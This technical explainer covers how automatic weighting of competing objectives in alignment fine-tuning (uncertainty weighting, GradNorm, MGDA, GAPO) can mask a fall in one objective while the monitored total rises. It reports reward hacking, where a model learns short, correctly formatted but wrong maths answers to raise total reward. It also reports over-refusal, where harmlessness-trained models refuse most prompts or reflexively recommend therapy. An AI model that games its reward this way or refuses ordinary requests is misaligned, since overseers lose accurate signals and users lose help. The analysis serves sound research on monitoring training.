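# How automatic balancing of competing objectives can hide failures in alignment fine-tuning

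## Competing objectives and the rules that set their weights

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing language model to a purpose, such as answering questions or translating documents. *Alignment* fine-tuning aims to make the model help its users, avoid causing harm and stay accurate. Each of these aims is an *objective*, represented in training by either a reward that should rise or a loss or cost that should fall. Most methods combine these numbers into a *total*, in which a *weight* sets how strongly each objective counts. Developers can fix the weights before training or use *automatic balancing*, which is any rule that changes the effective weights during training without a person setting them.

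OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains the models behind ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, and that their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

### Fine-tuning from human preferences

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then show people several responses to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and use this preference data to train a *reward model* to predict those choices. Finally, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring responses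 more likely.

A reward model gives each response one number. Under the usual formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the probability that people prefer response A to response B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a one-point lead for A predicts that 73% of people will choose it. The formula has no fixed zero point, so a score of 5 means nothing by itself. It also doesn't make a point from a helpfulness model equivalent to a point from a harmlessness model, so a person or a rule has to set the conversion rate. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe scoring as a lossy compression of many human aims into one number, which can give very different responses the same score.

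If the training pushes too hard on an imperfect score, the language model drifts towards text that scores well and serves nobody. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from before this step:

maximise: average reward − β × D_KL(tuned model ‖ reference model)

D_KL is the *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities that the tuned model and the reference model give to the same responses. For one prompt, it is the sum, over all responses y, of p(y) × ln(p(y)/q(y)), where p is the tuned model's probability and q is the reference model's. Suppose the reference model has only two possible responses to a request, a refusal and an answer, and gives each a probability of one half. If the tuned model refuses nine times in ten, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. It is the same if the tuned model refuses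 only one time in ten, so the divergence measures how far the model has moved but not in which direction. As Lambert explains, a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, and a smaller one lets it move further to increase reward. β is therefore a weight between two objectives, reward and closeness to the starting point, even when an RLHF run has a single reward model.

*Fidelity* can mean closeness to the starting model or faithfulness to a source text, as when a translation keeps the meaning of the original and adds nothing. When fine-tuning corrects a translation model's old mistakes, the corrections make the model more faithful to its source texts but less faithful to its starting model.

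### Why helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

The simplest way for a model to avoid giving a harmful answer is to give no answer, so harmlessness can conflict with helpfulness. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organised reply is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful, so a rater who has to pick one overall winner must first decide which quality matters more. Dai and colleagues therefore asked raters to judge the two qualities separately. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a *cost model*, which scores how harmful a response is, on the harmlessness judgements.

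Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had already measured the conflict in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They collected two datasets. In one, crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary text tasks and chose the more helpful response. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and marked the more harmful response. Reward models trained on only one dataset did much worse than chance on the other, so they tended to prefer its less helpful or more harmful responses.

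The conflict also showed up in the language models' behaviour. Many of the group's early RLHF models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think this happened because a model can score well on hostile prompts just by recognising them and declining, while being useful takes more skill. They found the imbalance by plotting the reward separately for hostile prompts and ordinary requests. Scores on hostile prompts had climbed to the upper tail of the scores in the preference data, while scores on ordinary requests had stayed within the usual range. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly solved the problem.

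Bai and colleagues also found that a reward model could learn from both datasets together, and that larger models lost less performance by doing so. More recent evidence is less encouraging, at least for small models. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both. The mixed models often did worse than the specialised ones. When at least one specialised model scored a test item correctly, the mixed model also did so about 57% of the time on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. Combining the objectives can therefore make the reward model worse at one of them before anyone sets a weight in the reinforcement learning step.

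### Weighted sums, gradients and Pareto optimality

Write H for a model's average helpfulness score and S for its average harmlessness score, with higher values better for both. The weighted sum is

T = w_H × H + w_S × S

Many studies make the weights add up to one. For example, *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) optimises w times helpfulness plus (1 − w) times harmlessness. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) illustrates the effect of such weights with a sexually explicit request. A model trained with a harmlessness weight of 0.8 flatly refused it, while a model trained with equal weights declined to write explicit content but offered a milder romantic scene.

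Training raises T by following its *gradient*, the direction and size of the parameter change that would most quickly increase it. Take a toy model with two adjustable parameters. Raising the first by one unit adds 2 to helpfulness and takes 1 from harmlessness. Raising the second adds 1 to helpfulness and leaves harmlessness alone. The gradient of helpfulness is then (2, 1) and that of harmlessness is (−1, 0). With both weights at 1, the gradient of the total is their sum, (1, 1), and a step of that size changes the scores as follows:

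- helpfulness: 2 + 1 = +3
- harmlessness: −1 + 0 = −1
- total: +2

Doubling the harmlessness weight changes the combined gradient to (0, 1). By the same calculation, helpfulness then increases by 1 and harmlessness does not change.

Reinforcement learning estimates such gradients from sampled responses, so whether objectives conflict depends on how their scores vary together across those responses. Lu and Jiang (2026) prove in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* that a sufficiently small update improves an objective if responses with a higher total score also tend to score higher on that objective, and worsens it if they tend to score lower. This tendency can reverse during training because the model's responses change.

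A model is *Pareto optimal* if no available alternative improves one objective without making another worse. The table continues the example. A is the starting model after the step (1, 1), and B and C are two other models that training might have produced.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total with both weights at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| A | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 12 |
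| C | 5.8 | 6.1 | 11.9 |

A, B and C are all Pareto optimal, but the starting model is not, since B and C beat it on both objectives. Yet A is less harmless than the starting model, so a proof that a method reaches a Pareto optimal model does not rule out that training made one of the objectives worse.

Maximising a weighted sum will never select C, the most even of the three, whatever the fixed weights are. C has a higher total than A only if the harmlessness weight is more than 1.09 times the helpfulness weight, and a higher total than B only if it is less than 0.89 times. No pair of weights meets both conditions. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason to change the weights during training. It also gives a practical reason: easy objectives soon stop improving, but under fixed weights they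 keep taking the same share of the training effort.

### Four kinds of automatic balancing

Rules that set weights from loss sizes come from multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once. They compute each objective's weight from how large its loss is, how noisy the loss is, or how fast it is falling.

Methods that *combine gradients* calculate a separate gradient for each objective and search for a mixture that serves all the objectives, ideally without making any of them worse. The weights are the proportions of the mixture at that step.

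A *multiplier on a constraint*, written λ, sets the weight of an objective expressed as a limit, such as an average harm score of at most zero. It rises while the model violates the limit and falls when the model meets it with a margin. Safe RLHF uses this method.

*Normalisation of rewards* rescales the scores before the model is updated, usually by subtracting an average and dividing by the spread. With several rewards, as *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) describes, the standard approach adds the weighted scores, then compares the sums across responses to the same prompt. The nominal weights stay fixed, but a reward that hardly varies across those responses has little influence on the comparison, so the effective weights change from prompt to prompt.

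### What counts as a hidden decline

A *hidden decline* is a fall in one objective, compared with the starting model, that the monitored number does not show. Let m be a measure of the objective, with higher values better. A hidden decline has occurred if

m(tuned model) < m(starting model)

by more than chance variation, on the same prompts and with the same scoring, while the monitored total improved or the monitored constraint read as satisfied. A claim of hidden decline therefore has to name the measure, the starting model and the number that the developers were watching.

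Whether a drop in performance counts as a hidden decline depends on the baseline. Lu and Jiang study a related failure but compare each objective with its own peak during training. In one of their experiments, a small model began with 2% of a set of maths problems right, peaked at about 50% and finished at about 36%. They count this as interference between objectives, but it is not a hidden decline, since the model ended far above its starting point. In their summarisation experiment, by contrast, coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.241 at the start to 0.054, as the summaries shrank from 44 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about four. The faithfulness score alone would not have revealed this loss. It rose because it measured only how much of the model's wording also occurred in the reference, and a very short summary has little room for stray words.

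An *accepted trade-off* may involve the same numbers. If a developer sees that model A has lost a point of harmlessness, decides that gaining three points of helpfulness justifies the loss, and releases the model, the loss is not hidden. Choosing the weights in advance is not enough to make a loss accepted, because nobody knows yet what losses the weights will cause.

A decline can be hidden even without automatic balancing. From the starting model to model A, both weights stayed at 1, helpfulness rose by 3 and harmlessness fell by 1, so the total rose by 2. Model B reaches the same total without a decline in either score, so the total is not enough to distinguish the two models.

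In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems with equal, fixed weights on three rewards: a correct answer, the required format and a suitable length. The model learned to write short, correctly formatted answers that were wrong. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 even though the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090, because the other two rewards together rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of a possible 2.

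Yuan and colleagues also compared the starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with the models trained from it under fixed weights and under three rules that adjust the weights automatically. The scores are averages over three maths benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Weighting | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed, equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
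| More weight to low-scoring rewards | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 79.2 |
| More weight to fast-improving rewards | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| More weight to lagging, unstable or stagnant rewards | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Two of the three automatic rules reduced the loss of accuracy but did not prevent it. The third, which Yuan and colleagues designed, was the only one to raise accuracy above the starting level, yet the model trained with it had the lowest mean of the four trained models. A developer who chose the model with the highest mean would have picked one that had become worse at maths. The result depends on the model's starting point. When the same team trained DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, which started at 8.5% accuracy, accuracy rose under every rule.

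When the weights change during training, totals from different steps also cannot be compared directly. The starting model scores 4 on helpfulness and 6 on harmlessness, for a total of 10 when both weights are 1. If a balancing rule changes the weights to 0.5 and 1.5, the total becomes 0.5 × 4 + 1.5 × 6 = 11, although the model has not changed. If training then lowers both scores by 0.2, the total is 0.5 × 3.8 + 1.5 × 5.8 = 10.6, still higher than the original 10. With fixed positive weights, a rising total means that at least one objective has improved, but this is not guaranteed when the weights change. Scoring both versions of the model with the original weights reveals the fall, from 10 to 9.6. Models A and B would still tie at 12, though, so telling them apart requires comparing each objective's score separately with the starting model's.

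## Weights set from loss sizes: uncertainty weighting and GradNorm

A multi-task network might label every pixel of a street photograph and also estimate each pixel's distance from the camera. The tasks share most of the parameters, and each usually has its own small output section, or head. Each task also has its own loss, measured in different units. Measuring distance in centimetres instead of metres multiplies an absolute-error loss by 100, so the distance task can dominate a plain sum of the losses. Several balancing rules avoid this by setting each loss's weight from the losses themselves.

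### Uncertainty weighting

Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, derived the weights from an assumption about noise. Suppose the correct answer for task i equals the network's prediction plus a random error with a normal distribution and variance σ_i². The best predictions are then those that make the observed answers most probable. Taking the negative logarithm of that probability and dropping constants gives

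minimise: Σ [ L_i / (2σ_i²) + log σ_i ]

where L_i is the squared-error loss. Training adjusts the σ_i along with the network's parameters. The weight on task i is 1/(2σ_i²), so a task with a higher noise estimate counts for less. The log σ_i term stops training from shrinking the total simply by raising every σ_i.

To find the best σ_i for a given loss, set the derivative to zero:

−L_i/σ_i³ + 1/σ_i = 0, so σ_i² = L_i

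The weighted loss L_i/(2σ_i²) is then L_i/(2L_i), which is 0.5 whatever the value of L_i. A task that the network does almost perfectly and a task that it does badly both contribute one half. Since log σ_i equals ½ log L_i, the objective for n tasks becomes

total = n/2 + ½ Σ log L_i

Only proportional changes matter in this total, so halving one loss offsets doubling another. Other kinds of loss give nearly the same result. For absolute errors, *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning* (Kirchdorfer, Elich and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best σ_i equals L_i, which makes every weighted loss 1. For classification, Kendall and colleagues used the approximation L_i/σ_i² + log σ_i. The same steps give a best σ_i² of 2L_i, so the weighted loss is again 0.5. This case includes cross-entropy, the usual loss for training language models to predict text.

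Suppose two squared-error losses both start at 0.10. Training then cuts the first to 0.01 and lets the second rise to 0.50.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First loss | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Second loss | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Plain sum | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Weight on first loss | 5 | 50 |
| Weight on second loss | 5 | 1 |
| Weighted losses | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Uncertainty-weighted total | −1.30 | −1.65 |

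The total falls by about 0.35 even though the second loss becomes five times larger. Because the first loss fell to a tenth of its value, the total would have fallen for any second loss below 1.0. If these were the losses of a starting model and its fine-tuned version on the same prompts, the lower total would hide the decline on the second objective.

The weight on the second loss also drops to a fifth of its old value just as that task gets worse. *AW-EL-PINNs* (2025), which applies the method to optimal control problems, describes the same feedback, in which a persistently large loss raises the noise estimate and so lowers the task's weight. This is sensible when the loss is large because the data are noisy, but harmful when training on another task has damaged the network, and the formula treats both cases alike.

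*D2ML* (2026), a paper on screening small molecules, tried a closely related rule in an exploratory run. That rule sets each task's weight to the geometric mean of the losses divided by the task's own loss. With up-to-date weights, the total in the example would fall from 0.20 to 0.14.

### When the algebra holds

The derivation assumes that every loss is positive. The total falls without limit as any loss approaches zero, and can be negative, as in the table. *Dynamic Restrained Uncertainty Weighting Loss for Multitask Learning of Vocal Expression* (2022) treats the negative values as a major disadvantage and describes a revised log term that keeps the total positive.

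The derivation also assumes that each σ_i has fully adapted to its loss. If both σ_i² were still 0.10 when the losses changed, the total would jump from −1.30 to 0.25, and a developer would notice. This warning disappears as the σ_i adapt. Kendall and colleagues found that they settled within a few hundred training iterations, whatever their starting values. Kirchdorfer and colleagues found much slower adaptation on NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes. After a poor start, the weights took about 100 of the 400 epochs (passes through the training data) to recover. A sudden decline might therefore be visible in the total for a while, but the σ_i have time to adapt to a gradual one.

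The logarithm does solve the problem of units, because multiplying a loss by a constant only adds a constant to its logarithm. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues, 2023) shows that the ideal version of uncertainty weighting therefore updates the network identically whether depth is in centimetres or metres. A newer rule, from *Bounded Precision-Geometry Scaling for Robust Multi-Task Learning under Loss Scale Mismatch* (2026), provably keeps its normalised weights unchanged when all the losses grow by the same factor. This property also means that a chart of the weights would stay flat if the model became worse at everything and every loss doubled. The proof covers the weights on a single batch of data, not the performance of the finished model.

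Under uncertainty weighting, halving a loss lowers the overall objective by the same amount however small the loss already is, so training keeps reducing losses that are already tiny. Kirchdorfer and colleagues observed this on CelebA, a collection of face photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes. The rule put much of its weight on a few attributes, and most training losses fell to nearly zero. For baldness, the loss on unseen photographs was lowest at epoch 5 and then rose while the training loss kept falling. The total training loss did not reveal this overfitting, which left the model worse on baldness than at epoch 5, though not worse than at the start of training.

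### How GradNorm sets its weights

The size of a loss is a poor guide to how strongly it affects the shared parameters. In the *D2ML* run without balancing, the screening stage that contributed most of the total loss supplied only 14.5% of the summed gradient norms in the shared part of the network. A gradient's norm is its length, and so measures how hard a loss pushes on the parameters. Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2018), in *GradNorm*, proposed setting the weights from these norms and from each task's rate of progress:

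1. Set every weight w_i to 1 and record each starting loss, L_i(0).
2. At each training step, compute the norm G_i of the gradient of w_i × L_i, usually only for the last shared layer to save time. Average the norms across tasks to get Ḡ.
3. Divide each current loss by its starting value, then divide this ratio by the average ratio across tasks. The result, r_i, is above 1 for a task that is lagging.
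4. Give each task a target norm of Ḡ × r_i^α. The developer chooses α, which controls how strongly the rule favours lagging tasks. With α = 0, all the targets are equal.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the sum of the gaps |G_i − target|, holding the targets fixed.
6. Rescale the weights so that they add up to the number of tasks.

In the earlier example, the first task's loss is at 0.1 times its starting value and the second's is at 5 times. With α = 1.5, the best setting that Chen and colleagues found for NYUv2, GradNorm sets the second task's target gradient norm to 50^1.5, or about 354, times the first's. With α = 0.12, it sets it to 1.6 times the first's. GradNorm therefore sets a larger target for the task that got worse, whereas uncertainty weighting gives the first task 50 times the weight of the second.

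However, a loss above its starting value triggers no special response, because step 3 compares tasks only with one another. If both losses double, both values of r_i are 1 and neither task gains priority. If one loss rises to 1.5 times its starting value and the other to 3 times, the first gets a below-average target even though it has also worsened.

Giving a task more weight also doesn't guarantee that it will improve. When Chen and colleagues trained networks on a face dataset, the predictions of glasses and head pose collapsed to the most common answer and never improved. GradNorm tends to keep raising the weights of stuck tasks like these, and because the weights have a fixed sum, the other tasks lose influence. Chen and colleagues suggested detecting these tasks and excluding them from the weight updates.

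If a developer used GradNorm for fine-tuning, L_i(0) would be the starting model's loss. The ratio in step 3 would then show whether an objective had become worse on the training data, and the developer could log it without extra computation. Chen and colleagues also allow a theoretical starting loss when the real one varies too much between runs. For a choice among C classes, this could be log C, the loss from guessing uniformly. A pretrained model may start far below that level, so using the theoretical loss could hide a decline in performance.

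### What GradNorm leaves out

GradNorm uses the lengths of the gradients but not their directions. Suppose three objectives have gradients of equal length, and the third points exactly opposite to the other two. With α = 0, all three lengths match their targets, so every weight stays at 1. The combined step then improves the first two objectives and worsens the third. With a positive α, the third objective gains weight as it falls behind, but it keeps getting worse until its weight exceeds 1.5, half the total of 3. Minimum-norm gradient methods take directions into account.

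The rule also has no measure of importance. A formatting loss and a safety loss with the same r_i get the same target norm.

Finally, GradNorm uses only training data, and even for a single objective, a lower training loss can accompany a higher error on unseen data. On an enlarged version of NYUv2, GradNorm's training loss for depth ended much higher than under equal weights, but its error on unseen images was about 5% lower.

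### The toy experiment and the criticism of uncertainty weighting

Chen and colleagues first tested GradNorm on artificial tasks that were statistically identical except for scale. A small network learned functions of the form σ_i × tanh((B + ε_i)x), where x is the input, B is a matrix shared by all tasks, ε_i is a matrix specific to one task, and σ_i is here a fixed scale factor. In the two-task version, the scales were 1 and 100, which made the typical squared error of the second task 10,000 times larger. With equal weights, the second task prevented the network from learning the first. GradNorm raised the first task's weight and achieved a lower combined test loss. Its advantage over equal weights was clearer in a ten-task version with randomly drawn scales.

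GradNorm was also more stable than uncertainty weighting in both versions. Uncertainty weighting makes each weight roughly inversely proportional to its loss, so if all the losses fall a hundredfold, all the weights grow about a hundredfold. This has the same effect as rapidly raising the learning rate, which sets the overall size of the training steps. Chen and colleagues found that networks trained this way learned quickly at first and then deteriorated. GradNorm avoids the problem by keeping the sum of the weights constant.

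To compare the methods, the team divided each task's test loss by its starting value and added up the results. They considered this fair only because the tasks differed in nothing but scale, and noted that no single number measures multi-task performance meaningfully in every situation.

On the larger images in the face dataset, the network misclassified gender 18.6% of the time with equal weights, 14.4% with GradNorm and 38.1% with uncertainty weighting. According to Chen and colleagues, uncertainty weighting had shifted weight from the classification tasks to locating facial landmarks. Even so, the landmark error was slightly higher than with equal weights, at 7.2% against 6.8%.

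### Dynamic Weight Average

*End-to-End Multi-Task Learning with Attention* (2018) introduced a simpler rule, Dynamic Weight Average, which needs the loss values but no gradients. For K tasks, the weight on task k is

λ_k = K × exp(ρ_k/T) / Σ exp(ρ_j/T)

where ρ_k is the task's loss in the last epoch divided by its loss in the epoch before. A higher temperature T makes the weights more even.

With T = 2, if the losses go from 0.10 and 0.10 to 0.01 and 0.50 in one epoch, the weights become 0.16 and 1.84. If the losses then stay there, both ratios and both weights return to 1, even though the second loss is still five times its original value. Slow deterioration barely changes the weights. A loss that grows by 2% per epoch while the other stays constant doubles in 35 epochs, but its weight never exceeds 1.01.

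Researchers still use the rule. *M2H* (2025) applied it to four vision losses, and *Netmarble AI Center's WMT21 Automatic Post-Editing Shared Task Submission* (2021) used it to train a model that corrects machine translations. *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) warns that a large loss can still dominate unless developers first bring the losses to similar sizes.

### Do adaptive weights beat tuned fixed ones?

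Kendall and colleagues compared uncertainty weighting with fixed weights on Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street scenes. They trained a single network to label each pixel (semantic segmentation), separate individual objects (instance segmentation) and estimate depth.

| Training | Segmentation overlap (higher is better) | Instance error (pixels) | Depth error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network for each task | 59.4% | 4.61 | 0.640 |
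| Equal weights | 50.1% | 3.79 | 0.592 |
| Best fixed weights from a search | 62.8% | 3.61 | 0.549 |
| Uncertainty weighting | 63.4% | 3.50 | 0.522 |

Uncertainty weighting beat equal weights by a wide margin but beat weights found by search by only a little. Kendall and colleagues suggested that the search was too coarse and that weights that change during training may have an advantage. Chen and colleagues trained 100 networks with random fixed weights for 15,000 of the usual 80,000 steps, and none matched GradNorm. But when they averaged GradNorm's weights over a run and retrained with those averages fixed, one of their two network designs did about equally well. In that design, GradNorm helped mostly by finding good weights rather than by varying them during training.

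Two studies from 2022 challenged the case for special methods of balancing objectives. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained models to translate English into French and one other language (Chinese, German or Romanian). For each pair, they trained 54 models, covering every combination of nine fixed weightings and six learning rates, and compared the best trade-offs with those from GradNorm and several other methods. With Chinese or German, some fixed weighting matched the trade-off reached by each adaptive method. In most of the runs where the team tracked the weights, they hardly changed. With Romanian, which had about 610,000 training examples against French's 41 million, fixed weights near 0.3 and 0.7 did better on unseen text than any adaptive method. Xin and colleagues did not test uncertainty weighting.

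Their experiments also show that the ranking of methods can depend on how a combined score is weighted. The minimum-norm method MGDA beat GradNorm when French counted for 90% of the score, but GradNorm won with equal shares. Insufficient tuning can also create apparent winners. The choice among sparse sets of learning rates changed results six to seven times as much as random variation between runs. On CelebA, published error rates for GradNorm ranged from 8.44% to 10.08%.

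Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, added the losses with equal weights and used standard measures against overfitting, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training. No special method consistently did better than equal weighting on three image datasets or on simulated robot tasks, and one took about 35 times as long per epoch on CelebA. Kurin and colleagues think the special methods help mainly by reducing overfitting. They left out rules that set weights only from loss sizes, so their results do not directly refute uncertainty weighting. They did test IMTL, which includes a rule for keeping every weighted loss at 1, but all its robot runs crashed from numerical overflow, possibly because nothing limited the weights.

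The two studies disagree about equal weights. Xin and colleagues found that good results on Cityscapes depended on giving segmentation a small weight, usually below 0.2, because the segmentation loss was about ten times the depth loss. A later benchmark by Kirchdorfer and colleagues supports this finding. With one network design, equal weights performed about 60% worse on average than separate networks on Cityscapes, while the best fixed weights, 0.02 for segmentation and 0.98 for depth, performed only 1.9% worse.

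Part of the dispute comes from the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter updates. Elich and colleagues compared Adam, which rescales each parameter's steps using its past gradients, with ordinary gradient descent with momentum. On Cityscapes, none of the Pareto optimal models were trained with ordinary gradient descent. The ranking of weighting methods also changed with the optimiser. For one network, uncertainty weighting came first under Adam but not under ordinary gradient descent. Adam does part of the balancing itself, because it cancels constant differences in loss scale within each task's head, though not in the shared parameters.

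Kirchdorfer and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for eight weighting methods. Fixed weights found by search performed well, but searching took many runs. Three tasks with steps of 0.1 already required 36 combinations, and a full search over CelebA's 40 tasks was impossible. Their own method turns inverse losses into weights that add up to one, has a single setting to tune, and usually came first or second on the combined score. A developer who looked only at that score would have missed a weakness with one Cityscapes network, where the method had the second-best combined score but the worst segmentation score, 0.674. The other methods scored at least 0.707 on segmentation, and a separate segmentation network scored 0.723.

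Later work has not produced a consistent ranking of these methods. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Analysis of Multi-Task Learning Efficiency*, tested 15 methods in the early stage of training. On a robotics dataset, GradNorm did so badly that they left it out of the results, while Dynamic Weight Average beat the baseline on all six measures. Vandenhende (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning for Visual Scene Understanding*, had also found discrepancies between earlier studies and suspected that the lack of standard benchmarks caused them. *USCNet* (2026), on classifying urinary stones, reports that adaptive weights beat several fixed settings. Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025), in *AutoScale*, found that good fixed weights tend to make the tasks' gradients similar in size, and they used measurements of this similarity to choose fixed weights without a compute-heavy search.

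### From vision to language models

Most of these experiments concern vision, and none tests whether a chatbot stays helpful or harmless, so applying them to language-model alignment is an inference. The log-sum derivation applies to any positive losses, but the rankings of methods may not carry over. In Kirchdorfer and colleagues' tests on NYUv2, the gap between the best and worst methods shrank from 13.0 percentage points on the weakest network to 3.1 on the largest. Weights might therefore matter less for large language models, although these are far larger than any of the vision networks tested.

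Rewards pose a further problem because they have no fixed zero point. To use uncertainty weighting, a developer would have to turn each reward into a positive loss, for example by subtracting it from an arbitrary ceiling. In the earlier example, the losses go from 0.10 and 0.10 to 0.01 and 0.50. If both ceilings were 1 higher, they would go from 1.10 and 1.10 to 1.01 and 1.50. The total would then rise by 0.11 instead of falling by 0.35, so an arbitrary constant determines whether the total reveals the decline in the second objective.

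## Combining gradients: methods that promise to harm no objective

GradNorm ignores the directions of the gradients, so its combined step can make an objective worse. Other methods look for a step that improves every objective.

### How MGDA chooses a step

The best-known of these is the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri described in a 2009 research report. For m objectives that should all rise, with gradients g_1 to g_m, it sets the weights by solving

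minimise: ‖α_1 g_1 + … + α_m g_m‖², where no α_i is negative and they add up to 1

The weighted averages that meet these conditions form the *convex hull* of the gradients. For two gradients drawn as arrows from the same origin, the hull is the straight line between their tips. MGDA finds the point of the hull closest to the origin, which gives the shortest combined gradient, d, and changes the parameters in that direction.

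Every objective gains at least ‖d‖² from a step along d, to first order (when the step is small enough for the gradients to stay accurate). If an objective gained less, shifting a little weight to its gradient would make the combined vector shorter, so d would not be the shortest. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* that objectives with weights strictly between 0 and 1 all gain equally.

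Suppose g_1 = (10, 0) and g_2 = (0, 1). The squared length of the mixture is 100α_1² + (1 − α_1)², which is smallest at α_1 = 1/101. The weights are about 0.01 and 0.99, and d is about (0.099, 0.990). The first-order gains are

- first objective: 10 × 0.099 = 0.99
- second objective: 1 × 0.990 = 0.99

Weights of one half each would have given gains of 50 and 0.5. MGDA equalises the gains measured in each reward's own units, so multiplying one reward by ten would change the weights.

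The method also resolves the conflict in the earlier toy model, where helpfulness had the gradient (2, 1) and harmlessness (−1, 0). With both weights at 1, a step changed the scores by +3 and −1. MGDA chooses weights of 0.3 and 0.7, so d = (−0.1, 0.3) and both scores rise by 0.1. Even if the step along d were as long as the original one, each score would rise by only 0.45, so avoiding the loss of harmlessness loses most of the gain in helpfulness.

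### One flat objective can stop the others

In the first example, let the second gradient shrink while the first stays at (10, 0).

| Second gradient | Weight on first objective | Step | Gain in each objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.01 | (0.099, 0.990) | 0.99 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.0001 | (0.001, 0.100) | 0.01 |
| (0, 0.01) | 0.000001 | (0.00001, 0.010) | 0.0001 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

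When the second gradient reaches zero, MGDA puts all the weight on it, so the combined vector is zero and training stops even though the first objective could still improve quickly. *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) explains that MGDA stops at any *Pareto stationary* point, where no direction improves every objective to first order. Such a point need not be Pareto optimal. In this case, a small step along the first gradient would raise the first objective without any first-order change in the second.

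A zero gradient doesn't necessarily mean that an objective has been met. If a model fails a task so consistently that every sampled response scores zero, the estimated gradient is also zero.

*MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) demonstrated the stall with two losses that share an optimum. MGDA got stuck on a curve where one loss was already at its minimum. Equal weights reached the shared optimum in 1,201 steps, and a version of MGDA that first scales every gradient to length one took 319. The paper's own version, which divides each gradient by the current value of its loss when calculating the weights, took 265.

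### GAPO: rescaling the gradients

Li and colleagues address the same problem with Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization (GAPO), which divides each gradient by its length raised to a power p before finding the shortest mixture. They prove that each objective's gain is then proportional to the length of its gradient raised to the power p. In the example with (10, 0) and (0, 1), p = 1 gives gains in the ratio 10 to 1, and p = 2 gives 100 to 1. An equal-weight sum also gives 100 to 1, so for perpendicular gradients p = 2 gives the same update direction as no balancing.

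The team fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B using the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They reversed the sign of the cost so that higher scores meant less harm. The table gives average scores on test prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, which also supplied the training prompts.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Mean of the two | Responses scored as harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
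| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 2.06 | 69.2% |
| Trained on helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | −1.12 | 38.9% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 2.92 | 99.5% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 6.64 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 7.70 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 7.24 | 82.2% |

MGDA and both versions of GAPO improved both objectives, so none of them produced a hidden decline on these measures. Training only on harmlessness did produce one, because the resulting model had a higher mean score than the starting model even though it refused most prompts and its helpfulness had collapsed.

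The scores come from the same models that supplied the training signal, so a response could score well just by exploiting those models' mistakes. Li and colleagues therefore also asked GPT-4o to compare the fine-tuned models' responses with the starting model's, using 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and 83 hostile ones for harmlessness. GAPO again did well on both with p = 1, and clearly better than with p = 2. They tested only one starting model.

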